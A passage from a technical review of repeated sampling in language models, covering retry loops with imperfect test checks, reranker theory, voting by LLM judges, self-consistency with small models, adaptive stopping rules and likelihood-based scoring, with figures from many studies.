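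The size of the effect depends heavily on the tests, and much of it came from problems where the original tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems. Better tests would raise the maximum accuracy every model could reach. People wrote the tests in both benchmarks, however, and a developer who relies on tests written by a language model may do worse. Such tests can also reject correct programs, which the tests in this experiment did not do.

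Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and reports that the false-positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report the opposite trend, but for a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong. The tests catch nearly all of a weak model's wrong programs because these are often broken in obvious ways, whereas a strong model's wrong programs tend to be almost right. But a weak model produces far more wrong programs, so wrong programs can still make up a larger share of those that pass. If Vicuna solved 10% of problems and GPT-4o 87% (figures chosen for illustration), about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, against 4% of GPT-4o's.

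A developer who upgrades the generating model therefore has to measure f again. The old value is likely to be too low, even if users get fewer wrong answers overall.

### How many attempts are worth making

So far an extra attempt has looked harmless as long as computation is cheap. That changes once a wrong answer is worse than none. Count a right answer as +1, no answer as 0, and a wrong answer as −c. An attempt is worth making only if

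pt > c(1 − p)f

In the earlier example, the chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer were 27% and 14%, so attempts are worthwhile as long as c is below 1.9. Above that, it is better not to use the model on this prompt. If p, t and f are known, the best number of attempts is either zero or as many as the developer can run.

In practice nobody knows p, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and a rejection is evidence that it is low. Answers to easy prompts usually pass the check early, so the prompts that still have no accepted answer after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The average precision of newly accepted answers therefore falls as sampling continues, even though the precision on each prompt stays constant.

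Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and a single attempt solves them with probability 0.87. The other 42% are hard, with a success probability of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following results, as shares of all tasks.

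| Attempt | Right answers added | Wrong answers added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

From the third attempt on, the loop adds more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and above about five times as much, the developer should make none.

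They also measured the best number of attempts directly from the real programs. For each HumanEval problem, they put 200 attempts in random order, checked up to K of them, returned the first that passed the original tests, and scored it against the extended tests. They repeated this 1,000 times and did not penalize computation. With c = 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With c = 10, the best K under their two-type model is zero for almost every language model.

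The number varies widely between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a small model, the share of wrong answers rose steeply with K. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The cost c also has to be set for each application. A wrong draft that a programmer will read anyway may do very little harm, while a subtle bug in security software could do far more harm than the working version does good.

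### A ranking that gets better with every attempt

Farinhas and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion about imperfect selectors. They study rerankers, which rank all N attempts and return the top one, and prove that the error rate of some imperfect rerankers falls to zero as N grows.

Farinhas and colleagues' main example is the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings. It assumes that the reranker randomly disturbs the true order, in which every right attempt ranks above every wrong one. Each swap of two neighbours needed to turn the true order into another ranking multiplies that ranking's probability by a number q between 0 and 1 (e^−λ in their notation). A perfect reranker has q = 0 and a random one has q = 1. The chance that the attempt in true position j is ranked first is proportional to q^(j−1). With q = 0.5 and many attempts, the best attempt comes first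 half the time and the next best a quarter of the time.

If a single attempt is wrong with probability ε, and the attempts are independent, the chance of returning a wrong answer is

P(wrong) = ([q(1 − ε) + ε]^N − q^N) / (1 − q^N)

For the model that is wrong 70% of the time, with q = 0.5 and ten attempts, the term in square brackets is 0.85. Its tenth power is 0.197, and subtracting q^10, which is about 0.001, gives 19.6%. With 30 attempts, the result is below 1%.

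The error vanishes because more attempts include more right ones. If three of ten attempts are right, a wrong one has to rank above all three to come first, which happens about 12% of the time. If 30 of 100 are right, it has to rank above all 30, and the chance is about one in a billion.

A selector that does better than random may still not bring the error rate to zero, however many attempts it chooses from. Farinhas and colleagues give a counter-example in which the best of N attempts is ranked first with a probability proportional to N, the next best to N − 1, and so on down to 1 for the worst. As N grows, the error rate approaches ε². With 70% of attempts wrong (ε = 0.7), that limit is 49%, which a perfect selector would reach with only two attempts. The table compares the chance of returning a wrong answer under each kind of selector, also with ε = 0.7.

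| Selector | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 70% | 2.8% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Mallows, q = 0.5 | 70% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Straight-line weights | 70% | 52.8% | 50.4% | 49% |
| Retry loop, t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 14% | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.1% |

The retry loop starts low only because it usually returns nothing after one attempt.

These figures are for a single prompt. For a set of prompts of varying difficulty, Farinhas and colleagues model each prompt's error rate as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Even with a perfect selector, the average error rate then falls only as N^−β, the same kind of power law that Schaeffer and colleagues found for coverage.

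For DeepSeek-Coder 7B on MBPP, the estimates are α = 0.1 and β = 0.309, which imply an error rate of 24% for one attempt and 11% for the best of ten. Doubling the number of attempts removes only about a fifth of the remaining errors, and halving the errors takes more than nine times as many attempts.

The error still approaches zero here, because a Beta distribution gives no weight to prompts that the model always gets wrong. Farinhas and colleagues prove more generally that if a reranker's error vanishes at every fixed level of difficulty, it also vanishes when difficulty varies. But their proof needs the same kind of assumption, which does not hold for a model that always gets some prompts wrong.

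### Random ranking errors and fixed blind spots

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about the selector's mistakes. In the Mallows model, every right attempt truly ranks above every wrong one, and mistakes are random changes to that order. Having more right attempts makes these mistakes less likely to lead the selector to a wrong answer. In the retry loop, some kinds of wrong attempt pass the check as easily as a right one. For example, the program that converts decimals to integers passes every original test, so the check cannot rank it below a correct program. Drawing more attempts produces more correct programs and more wrong programs of this kind, in the same proportion.

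A checker that scores attempts can still pick wrong answers, even with many attempts to choose from. Iyengar proves that as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of right answers among the highest-scoring attempts. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a judge gives full marks to 30% of right attempts and 2% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 attempts, on average 9 right ones and 1.4 wrong ones get full marks, so with many attempts the system returns a wrong answer about 13% of the time. This error would vanish only if the ratio of wrong to right attempts fell towards zero at the top of the scale. The Mallows model assumes that it does, but a real scorer may not behave that way.

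Farinhas and colleagues tested their formulas on real output. They drew 200 programs per problem from DeepSeek-Coder 7B, let the programs vote on the result of one test case, and fitted the curve on half of the 400 problems. The curve matched the failure rate on the other half reasonably well. But they counted a program as acceptable if it passed the three tests supplied with MBPP, the same kind of incomplete tests that Stroebl and colleagues treated as a fallible verifier. An incorrect program that passed all three tests would have counted as a success, so the experiment could not have revealed this kind of error. Farinhas and colleagues also say there is no simple way to tell whether a particular reranker follows the Mallows model.

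A check accepts wrong answers more often on some problems than on others. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests problems against the public example tests and then against the full set. On most problems, no wrong program passed the public tests, but on a few, a large share did. Retrying is about as safe as with a perfect check on most problems, but on those few it mostly finds wrong programs that pass the public tests. An average false-positive rate hides this difference, so it's more useful to look at which prompts the false positives come from.

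### Does it help to ask the judge again?

A single check can be wrong, so one remedy is to run it several times and take a vote. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) analyzes the effect of this voting on tasks with a fixed input and one clearly correct answer, such as extracting a word from a text. The judge is a language model that answers yes or no for each attempt.

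Their first theorem is the coverage formula. The next gives the probability that the judge accepts none of the N attempts,

P(nothing accepted) = (1 − [pt + (1 − p)f])^N

They call this event a pipeline failure, which is slightly misleading. If the judge accepts more wrong answers, the event becomes rarer even though the pipeline delivers more errors.

The theorem about votes deals with those errors. After the judge accepts an attempt, K further judgements decide by majority whether to keep it. Write T for the chance that the majority accepts a correct attempt and F for the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of wrong answers among those that survive is

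wrong share = (1 − p)fF / (ptT + (1 − p)fF)

If the judgements are independent and each accepts a wrong attempt less than half the time, F falls exponentially as K grows.

Rautenberg and Schippkus tried this with Qwen3-4B on three tasks. One asked for the sixth word of "She wore a bright red striped shirt to the party", and the model gave the correct answer, "striped", in 46% of 10,000 attempts. On the other two tasks it was right 33% and 59% of the time. The judge accepted 75% of right answers (t = 0.75) and 25% of wrong ones (f = 0.25). For the hardest task, the formula predicts that 40% of accepted answers are wrong after the first judgement alone, 18% after one further judgement, and 0.8% after a majority vote of 17 further judgements. The measured rates followed the formula closely.

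But Rautenberg and Schippkus simulated the judge in this experiment instead of using a language model. They took the true label of each attempt and flipped it independently with probability 0.25. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic of independent errors and shows that repeated attempts by Qwen3-4B behave like independent draws. It provides no evidence that a real judge's errors are independent, which the guarantee requires.

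Suppose instead that the judge has the same average error rates but always gives the same verdict on the same attempt. It accepts the same quarter of the wrong attempts and the same three quarters of the correct attempts every time, and always rejects the rest. All 17 votes then repeat the first verdict, and the wrong share stays at 40%.

Voting can even lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. In an example from Iyengar, the model is right 40% of the time, and the judge always accepts 90% of the correct attempts and never accepts the other 10%. Among the wrong attempts, 60% are persuasive and pass a single judgement with probability 0.75, and the rest pass with probability 0.05. With one judgement per attempt, 56% of accepted answers are right. With a very large number of votes, every persuasive wrong attempt is accepted, and precision drops to 50%. In general, voting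 lowers precision whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong attempts by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

With real judges, taking a majority vote can help on one task and make little difference on another. Iyengar used the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, a large model. On competition maths, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgement with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine judgements raised the share solved by 3.3 percentage points with 16 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

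Using different judges reduces the problem but does not remove it. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine judges on the same items, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them, or 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one. A common formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges,

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine judges, ρ was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a thousand judges would count for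 fewer than three.

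## When does a majority vote help a small model, and when does it hurt?

A majority vote works without a verifier as long as a program can compare the final answers, such as numbers or option letters. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes voting as a way to estimate the mode of the answer distribution, which is the model's most likely answer. With enough attempts, the vote almost always returns that answer, so voting helps on questions where that answer is correct and hurts on most of the others.

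### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. In a vote of five, the correct answer wins if at least three attempts give it, which has probability

P(correct wins) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table gives this probability for two values of p, along with the results for other numbers of votes.

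| Votes | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote over 101 attempts is almost never right.

The number of votes needed for a reliable result depends on the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this number grows as 1 divided by the square of the gap. With a 60–40 split, a 95% chance of the right result takes about 65 votes. With a 55–45 split, which has half the gap, it takes about 270. A selector that always picked a correct answer when one was present would need four attempts in either case. If the gap is zero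 or negative, extra votes don't help.

Across a benchmark, voting accuracy levels off at the share of questions whose most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts* and point out that accuracy can fall on the way to it. For example, suppose p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. Accuracy is 65% with one sample, 66% with three and 58% with 25, and it approaches 50% as more are added. It falls because the easy questions have little left to gain after a few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps dropping.

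Meanwhile, coverage keeps rising, as it did for Llama-3-8B on MATH. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) found the same with Llama-3-70B, a large model. Its coverage rose from 80.0% to 95.2% between 16 and 1,024 attempts, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 60%.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

The correct answer can win the vote even when the model is wrong more often than right, if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose again that p is 0.4, but the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers. The correct answer now wins a vote of five about 60% of the time (with ties broken at random) instead of 32%. With enough votes it almost always wins, because it leads each wrong answer by 30 percentage points.

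Li and Li give a more extreme example, in which a model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60%, and gives no usable answer 10%. If all its errors are the same and the correct answer loses ties, a vote over 16 attempts is right 7.4% of the time. If the errors are spread over 32 equally likely answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time. Coverage and single-attempt accuracy are identical in the two cases, so a developer can't use either to predict whether voting will work.

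Differences in format can also split the vote for a correct answer. If some attempts produce "0.5" and others "1/2", a program that compares text counts them as different answers. It should therefore convert answers to a common form before counting.

A developer can sometimes deliberately make wrong answers differ more between attempts. Li and Li asked Qwen3.5-4B to sort lists of 16 words and took a vote over 16 attempts at each list. The vote was right on 57.4% of lists when every attempt received the words in the same order, and on 78.5% when they shuffled the words differently for each attempt, although single attempts were no more accurate. Presumably a given word order tends to cause a particular mistake. Shuffling also made wrong answers coincide less often on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, but there it raised accuracy by only 0.26 points on 768 held-out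 questions, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Five votes with very small models

Yang and colleagues measured how often voting helps and harms two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They tested each model at 16-bit precision and with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. For each problem, they compared the greedy answer with a vote over five sampled answers. In the table, "helped" is the share of problems where the greedy answer was wrong and the vote was right, and "harmed" is the share where the greedy answer was right and the vote was wrong.

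| Model | Problems | Greedy | Vote of five | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
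| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting raised accuracy in seven of the eight tests and lowered it in one. The net changes were small, but many individual answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For the 16-bit Qwen model on GSM8K, the vote corrected 24 greedy answers and replaced 21 correct ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 1.5 points.

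The one loss, a 3-point drop for the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, is weak evidence by itself that voting hurts. The vote corrected 8 answers and spoiled 14. If it had been equally likely to help or harm on each of those 22 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The largest gain (22 corrected against 8 spoiled) is much harder to explain by chance.

Most of the harm came from votes in which the winning answer came from at most two of the five attempts. Such votes made up 72% of the 16-bit Qwen model's votes and 47% of the 16-bit Gemma model's, and they accounted for 80–90% of the harm across the two models and two precisions. In 42–67% of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five attempts and lost. In the rest, all five attempts were wrong although the greedy answer was right.

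Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits made weak winners more common. The winning answer's average share of the vote fell from 42% to 35% for Qwen and from 58% to 48% for Gemma. That could explain why voting did worst with a 4-bit model, but Yang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of rounding from other factors with their data.

Yang and colleagues ran each test with one random seed, so the results don't show how much the help and harm rates would change on a second run. The tests also cover only five votes, two maths benchmarks and models of up to a billion parameters. They expect less harm with more votes or with models trained to reason, but did not test either.

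### A better average, and harm on most questions

Voting can also make larger small models less accurate when the questions are hard. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 four-option science questions from GPQA. For each question, he drew 64 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the average accuracy of a single attempt with that of a vote over all 64.

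Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

These results are compatible because voting lowers accuracy on more questions than it raises, but the gains are larger than the losses. For example, suppose that on six of ten questions a model is right 20% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, and that on the other four it is right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy with a single attempt is 36%. With many votes, accuracy falls to 0% on the first six questions and rises to 100% on the other four, so the average rises to 40% even though voting made the model less accurate on most of the questions.

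Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, because a correct answer that is not the most likely one has a probability below 50%. With four options, the correct answer can be the most likely one at just over 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

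The harm rates are less alarming than they sound, because the model usually got most of the affected questions wrong even without voting, and voting removed its occasional correct answers. Llama's single-attempt accuracy was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a model guessed with a slight preference for one option on each question, voting would lower its accuracy on about three quarters of the questions but leave its average at 25%.

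For a developer who must treat every question the same way, the average is the relevant measure. The harm rate shows what a developer could gain by voting on only some questions. Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%. That figure is somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same attempts to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy.

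### Can the model's confidence show when a vote is wrong?

To get some of this gain without an answer key, a program needs a signal that separates good votes from bad ones. Bahuguna examined three signals that require no verifier.

The first was agreement. The program drew eight attempts and returned the most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it voted over 64. This was almost as accurate as always voting over 64 (36.8% against 36.9% for Qwen) and used an average of 40 attempts. It could hardly have been more accurate than the full vote, because an answer that six of eight attempts share will nearly always win the larger vote too. When at least 75% of Qwen's attempts agreed, the shared answer was correct only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy on the questions with the least agreement.

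The second signal was entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it out. Bahuguna averaged entropy over the whole response. Responses averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the mean entropy mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Using it to decide when to vote did not improve accuracy either.

He therefore measured confidence at the answer itself, as the margin between the log-probabilities of the chosen letter and the next most likely one. This signal failed for a different reason. Even attempts that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the chosen letter over the next most likely one. The model's reasoning seems to have settled the choice before it writes the letter.

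Across questions, the margin exceeded 10 for 82.0% of correct attempts and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same question, the difference disappeared. A signal like this might help a program decide which questions to pass on, but not which of several conflicting answers to return. He measured the margin only on Qwen and did not build a selector that used it.

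Agreement is more informative on other tasks. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. A chance of 50% means agreement carries no information. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it was 95% with the model's reasoning mode off and 92% with it on. For Gemma-3-12B, which is slightly above the small-model size range, it was only 60.5% on GPQA Diamond.

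Part of the difference comes from lucky guesses. Gemma's accuracy on that test was 38.6%. If it answered some questions reliably and picked at random among four options on the rest, about 18% of its answers would be reliably right and another 20% right by chance. No signal taken from its own output could distinguish the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, and Althoubi calculates that this limits any such signal to 73.5%.

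### Reasoning makes errors coincide, but on fewer problems

Many current small models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Althoubi tested how this affects voting by switching the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off. Each model had the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training could not explain the results. He sampled eight answers to each question in three sets of maths problems and two multiple-choice tests.

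To measure how often errors coincide, he used a collision index, the probability that two wrong attempts at the same problem, picked at random, give the same answer:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong attempts and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If five attempts are wrong, three with the answer 12 and two with 15, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4. A high value means the wrong votes tend to go to one answer.

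| Test (Qwen3-8B) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 |

The index rose on all five tests for both models. Each individual difference is uncertain, but ten increases out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which changed the set of problems they got wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the index rose in the other nine.

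On its own, this should make voting worse. But reasoning also left fewer problems on which less than half the attempts were correct, where a vote could easily pick a wrong answer. Across both models and all five tests, the share of such problems fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. For the 8B model on GPQA Diamond, it fell only from 47.0% to 33.9%.

Across eight models on MATH-500, a majority vote over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors in single attempts, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Voting raises a reasoning model's accuracy by fewer percentage points mainly because the model makes fewer errors to begin with. When most attempts at a problem were wrong, the vote still picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but that difference was not statistically significant.

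Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's tests. Reasoning training can't be the cause there, because neither of Bahuguna's models had it. The table supports a simpler explanation. On GPQA Diamond, even with reasoning off, two wrong answers matched 65% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Those options are designed to be plausible, so a model that doesn't know the answer may keep choosing the same one.

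### Weighting votes by confidence

A program can weight each vote by some measure of confidence instead of counting all votes equally. If three attempts give 12 with a weight of 0.5 each, and two give 15 with a weight of 0.9 each, 15 wins by 1.8 to 1.5.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as token probabilities, answer length and hedging words like "maybe", and one method combined six signals. After correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than a plain vote. Even before the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, when about 14 would be expected to pass by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave equivalent results in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

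*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small study of one model, GPT-4.1 nano, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The model stated its confidence along with each answer. Over 16 attempts on eight classification tasks, weighting votes by this confidence beat a plain vote, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a signal that requires more computation. It cuts off each chain of reasoning partway, generates the rest again, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. For questions with two possible answers, it proves that this weighting can recover the correct answer even when the wrong one is more common, provided that correct chains reproduce their answer more often than wrong chains do. Its experiments found this difference across the models and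 benchmarks tested. Althoubi's signals all came from text the model had already written, so his null result does not rule this method out. A fair test would give the plain vote the same extra computation, although more samples would not help the plain vote on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

### Stopping when one answer is clearly ahead

If the first four attempts agree, the next twelve will rarely change the result. Adaptive stopping avoids these extra samples by drawing one attempt at a time and stopping once the most common answer is far enough ahead.

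*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the standard rule for deciding when to stop sampling, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. The rule starts by assuming that the leader's true share of the votes between these two answers is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After the votes, the share follows a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. Sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, the rule stops after a score of 4–0 (96.9%), 6–1 (96.5%) or 8–2 (96.7%), but not after 3–0 (93.8%).

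Rules of this kind can make most of the attempts unnecessary. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) tested a similar rule on MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, which is above the small range. With the rule, an average of three attempts per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed ten attempts, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. The rule reduced tokens by less than it reduced attempts, because it stops earliest on easy problems, where answers are often short.

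A stricter rule stops sampling only when no remaining votes could change the winner. With a budget of five attempts, it stops at 3–0. Li and Li tested this rule on five current models, from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Qwen3.5-4B, with a budget of 16 attempts. It saved 28–30% of the attempts and returned the same answers as the full vote, including the wrong ones. It can never save more than half, because after fewer than half the attempts another answer could still catch up. Statistical rules saved more, but they changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 answers. The time saved depends on the hardware. A server that can run all 16 attempts at once finishes sooner by doing so, although it uses more computation.

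*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing an answer, using the same attempts by Qwen2.5-7B at 80 questions from GSM8K and 80 from MATH. It also tested its own rule, which can refuse to answer when no candidate leads.

| Rule | GSM8K: average attempts | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: average attempts | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 81.2% | 1 | 48.8% |
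| Vote over 8 | 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% |
| Vote over 16 | 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% |
| Early stopping (window of 3) | 4.3 | 88.8% | 6.0 | 73.8% |
| Stop or refuse | 6.2 | 93.8% of those answered | 7.8 | 82.5% of those answered |

Voting raised this model's score on MATH by 25 points because its most likely answer was usually correct. Early stopping matched a majority vote over 16 attempts while using about a third as many attempts or fewer.

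The refusal rule raised accuracy on the answered questions but left 15 GSM8K questions and 40 MATH questions unanswered. A majority vote would have answered 10 of the 15 and 26 of the 40 correctly. On MATH, the rule gave up 26 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. With only 80 questions per set, the accuracy gain could also be due to chance.

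A program that checks the score after every attempt has many chances to stop while an answer leads only by chance. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule whose error rate stays below a chosen limit however often the program checks. Such guarantees can require far more attempts than a small device can run. Liu and colleagues calculate that a version of their own rule with such a guarantee needs about 90 attempts to confirm the leading answer when it is 80 points ahead of the runner-up, and 1,600 when it is 40 points ahead.

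Even then, the guarantee is only that the vote has found the model's most likely answer. Ota and colleagues call this "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". If a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital, the standard rule stops after four samples, the fewest possible, and returns Sydney. Adaptive stopping therefore reduces the number of samples without making voting more accurate, unless the program can also return no answer.

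Paying a provider for each attempt adds a separate risk. *Strategic Self-Consistency* shows that a dishonest provider can generate and charge for extra answers while making each one look necessary under the stopping rule.

### Deciding whether to vote at all

A gate decides, before any voting, whether to vote at all. Yang and colleagues built one that first generates the greedy answer, then uses information from that run to decide whether to sample more. The simplest version used only the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step. Another combined 12 features, including prompt length and token entropy.

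They set each gate to skip as many votes as possible while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting. The table gives the results across both sets of problems. Always voting takes five generation passes per problem. The last column, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how much of the always-voting accuracy a developer would keep by never voting.

| Model | Votes skipped | Passes per problem | Accuracy kept with the gate | Accuracy kept by never voting |
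|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | 86.0% | 1.56 | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | 99.3% | 1.03 | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | 44.7% | 3.21 | 98.8% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 57.9% | 2.68 | 98.5% | 84.7% |

Voting added so little accuracy for the Qwen models that a developer could skip the gate and use the greedy answer. The gate was more useful for Gemma, which would have lost about a sixth of its accuracy without voting.

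The savings are better established than the accuracy. The lower ends of the uncertainty ranges for the accuracy kept fall between 76% and 86%, and Yang and colleagues chose each threshold on the same problems they used to report the result. They also calculate that a perfect gate, which votes only where voting turns a wrong answer into a right one, would score 9–74% higher than always voting, in relative terms. No real gate can be expected to come close, because part of that margin comes from chance differences between the greedy answer and one particular set of five attempts, which can't be predicted from the greedy run.

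## Can a model score or judge its way to the best attempt?

Voting doesn't work on summaries, emails and most other free text, and it fails when the correct answer is not the most common one. Scoring has neither restriction. A correct answer can win even if only one attempt in ten contains it, as long as it gets the highest score. Finding a score that tracks quality is difficult. The score can come from the generating model's own probabilities, the similarity between attempts, the same model acting as a judge, a separate model trained to score, or a larger judge.

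### The model's own likelihood

The cheapest score is the likelihood, the probability that the generating model assigned to its own answer. For an answer y of L tokens to a prompt x, its logarithm is

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

No term is above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total, and the score favours short answers. A two-token reply at 50% probability per token has a likelihood of 25%, while a 20-token reply at 90% per token has a likelihood of only 12%, although the model was much surer of each token. Dividing the total by L removes this bias. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, exp(−log p(y | x) / L), where lower is better. The short reply has a perplexity of 2.0 and the long one 1.1.

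Averaging still favours predictable text. Once an answer has repeated a sentence, the next repetition is easy to predict, so an answer stuck in a loop can have very low perplexity. The dull replies about the ocean that Meena scored highly are a milder case of the same problem.

Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, sampled several responses from models of 8 to 72 billion parameters and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. A separate model computed the perplexity without seeing the prompt, so the score measured fluency and could not detect an answer to the wrong question. A judge model then compared the chosen response with a single random one. Choosing by perplexity improved responses to open-ended prompts in nine languages. On prompts that were mostly about maths and programming, it gave no consistent gain, and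 in some cases more attempts made the responses worse.

### Similarity to the other attempts

Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the attempt that is most similar, on average, to the others:

score(yᵢ) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(yᵢ, yⱼ)

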